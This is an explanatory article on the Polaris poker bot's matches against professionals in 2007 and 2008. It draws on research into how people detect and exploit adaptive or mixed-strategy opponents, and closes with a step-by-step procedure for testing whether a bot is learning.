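| 1 | A nickname | Mr. Pink, fixed | −$70 (draw) | 47 |
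| 2 | A new nickname | Mr. Orange, fixed | −$925 (loss) | 62 |
| 3 | That the bot would adapt | Two teams of three strategies | +$820 (win) | 32 |
| 4 | That Mr. Pink was back | Mr. Pink, fixed | +$570 (win) | 65 |

The players won the match by two sessions to one and finished $395 ahead, or about 40 big blinds over 4,000 hands. Luck alone gave each session's result a standard error of 70 to 90 mbb/hand, while a lead of only 25 mbb/hand was enough to win a session.

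### Did the threat of learning help the bot?

Johanson concluded from the match that the mere threat of learning can help a bot. He pointed to Eslami's uncertainty in session 1 and to what both players said after session 2. They suggested that Mr. Pink and a slightly calmer Mr. Orange would make a strong team, because they wouldn't know whether a bet came from Orange's aggression or from Pink having a good hand. Johanson thought the players might have done worse in session 4 if his team had entered both bots, even with the bug.

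The results give this idea little support. Sessions 1 and 4 come close to an experiment, because the players faced the same strategy both times but knew only in session 4 that it wouldn't learn. They lost $70 in session 1 and won $570 in session 4, as Johanson's idea would predict. But after adjusting for luck, Polaris had an edge of 47 mbb/hand in session 1 and 65 in session 4, so the players did no better when they knew. Polaris had its smallest edge in session 3, when they expected it to adapt. Each estimate has a standard error of 25 to 30 mbb/hand, so all these differences could be chance.

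The best evidence for the threat comes from Eslami's half of session 3. He faced almost the team the players had suggested: Mr. Pink, another near-equilibrium strategy, and Mr. Orange. Polaris's estimated edge over him was 140 mbb/hand, compared with 53 to 59 in his other sessions. Laak faced one near-equilibrium strategy and two restricted Nash responses, which give up some safety to exploit particular opponents. Polaris's estimated edge over him was −76 mbb/hand, the only negative estimate in the match. This comparison rests on only 500 hands per player, but it suggests that a mixture of sound styles may be harder for a professional to play against than an attempt at exploitation.

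In theory, the mere possibility that a bot is adapting costs nothing to a player who responds with balanced play, since the guarantee of balanced play holds whether or not the bot learns. That possibility can cost a person money only if they find balanced play hard to keep up, or if they change their play to counter adjustments the bot never made.

### Polaris in 2008

A year later, seven professionals from the coaching site Stoxpoker played six sessions of the same kind, two online and four in Las Vegas. Polaris now had five strategies and switched among them during each session, choosing whichever seemed likely to do best against the opponent's recent play. One was balanced, and the researchers had computed the other four with slightly altered payoffs to make them more aggressive in different ways. The official results come from the CPRG, and the estimates are again from Johanson.

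| Session | Players | Players' combined result | Polaris's estimated edge, mbb/hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online 1 | Hawrilenko and Palansky | +$25,500 (win) | Not available |
| Online 2 | Grudzien and Hendon | −$120,000 (loss) | 63 |
| Las Vegas 1 | Grudzien and Hendon | −$5,000 (draw) | −4 |
| Las Vegas 2 | McRoberts and Acosta | +$50,000 (win) | 32 |
| Las Vegas 3 | Newhouse and Palansky | −$56,000 (loss) | 88 |
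| Las Vegas 4 | Hawrilenko and Palansky | −$89,500 (loss) | 127 |

Polaris won three sessions, lost two and drew one. The big blind was $1,000 (Harris, 2008, *Polaris 2.0 Defeats Stoxpoker Team in Man-Machine Poker Championship Rematch*), so the players won the first online session by only $500 more than the margin for a draw. The first estimate is missing because a technical error destroyed the record of which strategy Polaris used in each hand.

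Michael Bowling, who led the Alberta group, told Johnson that he repeatedly heard players exclaim that they had never seen a human do that, and that switching strategies "really threw the humans for a loop". In the University of Alberta's *Artificial Intelligence takes home the pot at the poker table* (2008), he said players might watch one match, form an idea of how Polaris played, and then face a completely different strategy when they sat down. His account is good evidence that the switching surprised people, but it doesn't show how much the surprise affected their results.

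Polaris's strategies had also improved. Three of the five came from a simplified game twice as detailed as the largest one used in 2007. A perfect opponent could have won 227 to 264 mbb/hand against each of the five, compared with 276 against the 2007 bot. Because the five were about equally hard to exploit, Polaris risked little by switching among them, even when it chose badly.

The estimated edges average 61 mbb/hand over the five sessions that Johanson could analyse in 2008 and 52 over the four in 2007, a difference well within the margin of error. But the 2008 players specialised in this form of poker, and many professionals considered one of them, Matt Hawrilenko, the best in the world at it, so holding the same edge against them may be an improvement. Nobody played the 2008 strategies with the switching turned off for comparison.

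Polaris's estimated edge rose over the four Las Vegas sessions, and Johnson's report says the bot improved as it learned. But its opponents also changed, and much of the rise comes from the results of IJay Palansky, who played in the last two sessions and lost money in all three that he played.

### Why a changing opponent is hard to read

People have trouble reading even an opponent who never changes. In *Do We Detect and Exploit Mixed Strategy Play by Opponents?*, Shachat and Swarthout (2003) had 102 students play 200 rounds of a simple game in which each player chooses left or right and the equilibrium strategy is to choose left two-thirds of the time. Each student played against a computer that chose left at a fixed rate between 19% and 91%, and the screen always showed the full history of play. The students reliably moved towards the best response only when the computer's rate was more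 than 15 percentage points from equilibrium. In one of the two roles, some students failed to profit even from a computer that chose left about 30% of the time.

Another problem is that old observations lose value when the opponent may change. Shachat and Swarthout modelled this with a discount rate, δ. Before each new observation, the player multiplies the weight of all earlier ones by δ. Their estimates of δ for individual students ranged from 0.46 to about 1, where 1 means the player forgets nothing.

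Suppose a river bettor discounts past observations by a factor of 0.9 per bet, so that one from 20 bets ago counts only 12% as much as the latest. However long the match lasts, the bettor's estimate of the caller's folding rate is never more accurate than one from 19 equally weighted bets, which has a standard error of about 11 points. The caller's folding rate would have to be about 23 points from balance before the bettor could be fairly sure of it.

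A bettor who counts all past bets equally can estimate the caller's folding rate with a standard error of 3.5 percentage points after 200 bets, but the estimate can be badly wrong if the caller changes. If the caller folds 60% of the time for the first 100 bets and 40% for the next 100, the full record shows 50%. The bettor would conclude that the caller was balanced, though bluffing was profitable in the first half and a mistake in the second.

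Experiments show that people do adjust to unannounced changes in an opponent's play, but it takes them time. *Learning about Learning in Games through Experimental Control of Strategic Interdependence* (Shachat and Swarthout, 2008) describes a 1962 study by Lieberman in which the opponent played an equilibrium strategy for 100 rounds and then, without warning, an exploitable one for 100 more. Players chose the best response about 20% of the time just after the change and about 70% by the end. The best response lay in the same direction as the players' own equilibrium strategy, so they may have moved toward it for a reason other than the opponent's change.

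In *Mind-Reading and Behavior-Reading against Agents with and without Anthropomorphic Features*, the opponents switched from straightforward to deceptive play in the fourth of 15 games. Nearly everyone lost the deciding round of that game, but people won more than half of those rounds in later games. They had only one lasting change to learn, whereas Polaris in 2008 could switch repeatedly within a session.

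Partners who pool their records can normally learn faster, because together they have more observations, but this fails if the bot plays differently against each of them. Suppose a caller in the river game calls 70% of one partner's bets and 30% of the other's. If each makes 100 bets and they pool their records, they will find 100 calls in 200 bets and conclude that the caller is balanced. In fact, the first partner would gain 0.10 per deal by never bluffing, and the second would gain the same amount by always bluffing. The professionals who played Libratus could pool their hands safely, because all four faced the same program.

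A player may also believe that an opponent is adapting when it is not. Abu-Akel, Apperly and colleagues (2020), in *Re-imaging the intentional stance*, told 24 students that they were playing rock-paper-scissors against four opponents: a professional player, a person following a script, an artificial intelligence that analysed their strategy, and a program following a script. All four opponents' moves were random. After 50 rounds against each, none of the students expressed doubt about who they had been playing. Brain scans showed more activity in regions linked to thinking about other minds when the students believed that their opponent was reasoning about them. The students won about equally often against all four, so their results gave them no reason to doubt what they had been told. A poker player who suspects that a randomly mixing bot is learning is in much the same position.

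### The price of finding out

Testing how an opponent reacts can cost a player money. Johanson notes that people can usually afford an inferior play against an equilibrium bot while they look for weaknesses, because the bot isn't designed to exploit such plays. A more aggressive bot builds larger pots, so the same test costs more, which may be one reason Mr. Orange was so hard to play against.

In *Cognitive load and mixed strategies*, Duffy, Naddeo and colleagues (2018) put 130 students in nearly the same position as someone facing an unknown bot. They told the students that some computer strategies could be exploited and that others were designed to exploit their opponents. Each student played 50 rounds against one computer of each kind, without knowing which was which. A student who played the equilibrium strategy could be sure of an average of 0.67 points per round.

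One exploitable computer chose each of its two moves at random half the time. Students earned 0.79 against it, when the best response would have earned 1.00. They also earned 0.79 against a computer that repeated a three-move pattern, when the best response would have earned 1.33. The exploiting computers played their equilibrium strategy half the time and otherwise tried to take advantage of the student's habits. Students earned 0.64 against the one that tracked how often they chose each move, slightly less than safe play guarantees. They earned 0.72, slightly more than that guarantee, against the one that looked for a tendency to repeat winning moves. People in doubt about their opponent thus missed most of the extra profit available but lost very little, although they would probably have lost more to stronger exploiters.

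Students also had to remember a one-digit or six-digit number while they played. Those with the easier task improved more over the 50 rounds, but there is some evidence that they earned less overall. Duffy and colleagues suggest that these students, with more attention to spare, experimented too much in the early rounds and didn't have time to earn back what this cost them.

### Predictable learners

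A bot that learns in a predictable way can be easier to beat than one that doesn't learn at all. Shachat and Swarthout's 2008 review includes an experiment by Messick in which the computer always chose the best response to the player's past choices. People beat it comfortably, and won even more from a version that remembered only the last five rounds. Duersch, Kolb and colleagues tested people online against several learning programs in *Rage against the machines*. People exploited all of them except one that worked by imitation. They often used "strategic teaching", making moves now to influence what the program does later.

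In the river game, a bettor could bluff with every worthless hand until a learning caller calls more often, and then stop bluffing. The bettor earns less than balanced play would while the caller goes from calling 50% of the time to 70%, and more afterwards, until the caller learns to fold again. If the caller unlearns as fast as it learned, the gain only cancels the loss. The bettor earns more overall if the caller unlearns more slowly, which may happen after a long match with a bot that weighs all its past hands equally.

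In Shachat and Swarthout's own experiment, pairs of people played each other for 23 rounds before a learning program secretly replaced each person's opponent. The programs detected imbalances in people's play more sensitively than people did, but they adjusted too weakly to earn more than a human in the same seat. In most cases people played much the same way against the programs as against other people. In *Humans versus computer algorithms in repeated mixed strategy games* (Spiliopoulos, 2008), people played 100 rounds against each of three programs designed to exploit common human habits, and they played differently depending on the program. All these games have only a few possible moves, so a player can work out a program's rule far more easily than in hold'em.

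### A player's procedure

A player facing an unknown bot heads-up can start with balanced play, which limits losses if the bot adapts, and then test the bot in ways that cost little. In the river game, the cheapest test for a bettor is to bluff with every worthless hand. This costs nothing against a balanced caller whose strategy never changes, while checking an unbeatable hand would cost half a unit each time.

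1. Bluff with half of the worthless hands until the bot has faced 100 bets, and count its calls. Let the second hand of a clock decide when to bluff.
2. Bluff with every worthless hand for 200 deals, and count the calls in the last 100. The first 100 give the bot time to learn.
3. If the second count is at least 14 higher than the first, treat the bot as adapting and go back to balanced play.
4. If both counts are 40 or lower, treat the bot as one that folds too much and keep bluffing.
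5. After any other result, go back to balanced play.
6. If the bot ever calls 15 bets in a row during step 2, stop the test at once.

Randomizing with a clock helps because knowing that they need to be random doesn't seem to make people more so. Wong, Merholz and Maoz (2021), in *Characterizing human random-sequence generation in competitive and non-competitive environments*, had students play 200 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a computer that exploited patterns in their play. Students who were told this, and that they had to be as random as possible to win, played no more randomly than students who weren't told.

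The player should write the thresholds down before starting, because it is easy afterwards to find a reason to treat 8 extra calls as evidence that the bot is adapting. A bot whose calling rate stays at 50% will show 14 or more extra calls only about 3% of the time. If the rate has risen from 50% to 70%, the test will detect the change about four times in five. A rise of only a few points will usually go unnoticed.

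The table shows how much step 2 costs compared with 200 deals of balanced play, which would earn 150 units on average. One unit is the size of the pot before the bet.

| How the bot responds | Average gain or loss over the 200 deals |
|---|---|
| Always calls 50% | 0 |
| Always calls 40% | +10 |
| Calls 60% in the first 100 deals and 70% in the rest | −15 |
| Calls every bet from the start, and the player ignores step 6 | −50 |
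| Calls every bet from the start, and the player stops after 15 | −4 |

Over 200 bets, a balanced caller will call 15 times in a row only about 0.3% of the time, so step 6 rarely ends the test without good reason.

Winnings are a poor way to judge the result. Over 200 deals in which the bettor bets every hand, luck gives the winnings a standard deviation of about 15 units, as large as the whole loss to the bot that gradually learns. The player could easily finish above the expected 150 units while the bot was learning to call, or below that against a bot that never changed.

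Even a clear rise in calls doesn't prove that the player caused it, since the operator might have updated the program or the bot might change its play on a timer. The player can check further at no cost by returning to balanced play. If the bot's calling rate falls back over the next few hundred bets, it was probably responding to the bluffs. If the rate stays high, the player can stop bluffing and gain 0.10 per deal for as long as the bot calls 70% of bets. The player should keep counting calls, though, because a bot with a long memory may take hundreds of deals to lower its rate.

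In hold'em, collecting 100 river bets can take thousands of hands, so it is better to test preflop decisions, which come up far more often and involve smaller pots. A suitable test is to always raise hands that balanced play sometimes raises and sometimes folds, and to count how often the bot reraises. Because balanced play sometimes raises these hands anyway, this should cost little against a balanced bot. Raising much weaker hands would give the bot a more obvious habit to react to, but the player would lose money on them even if the bot never reacted.
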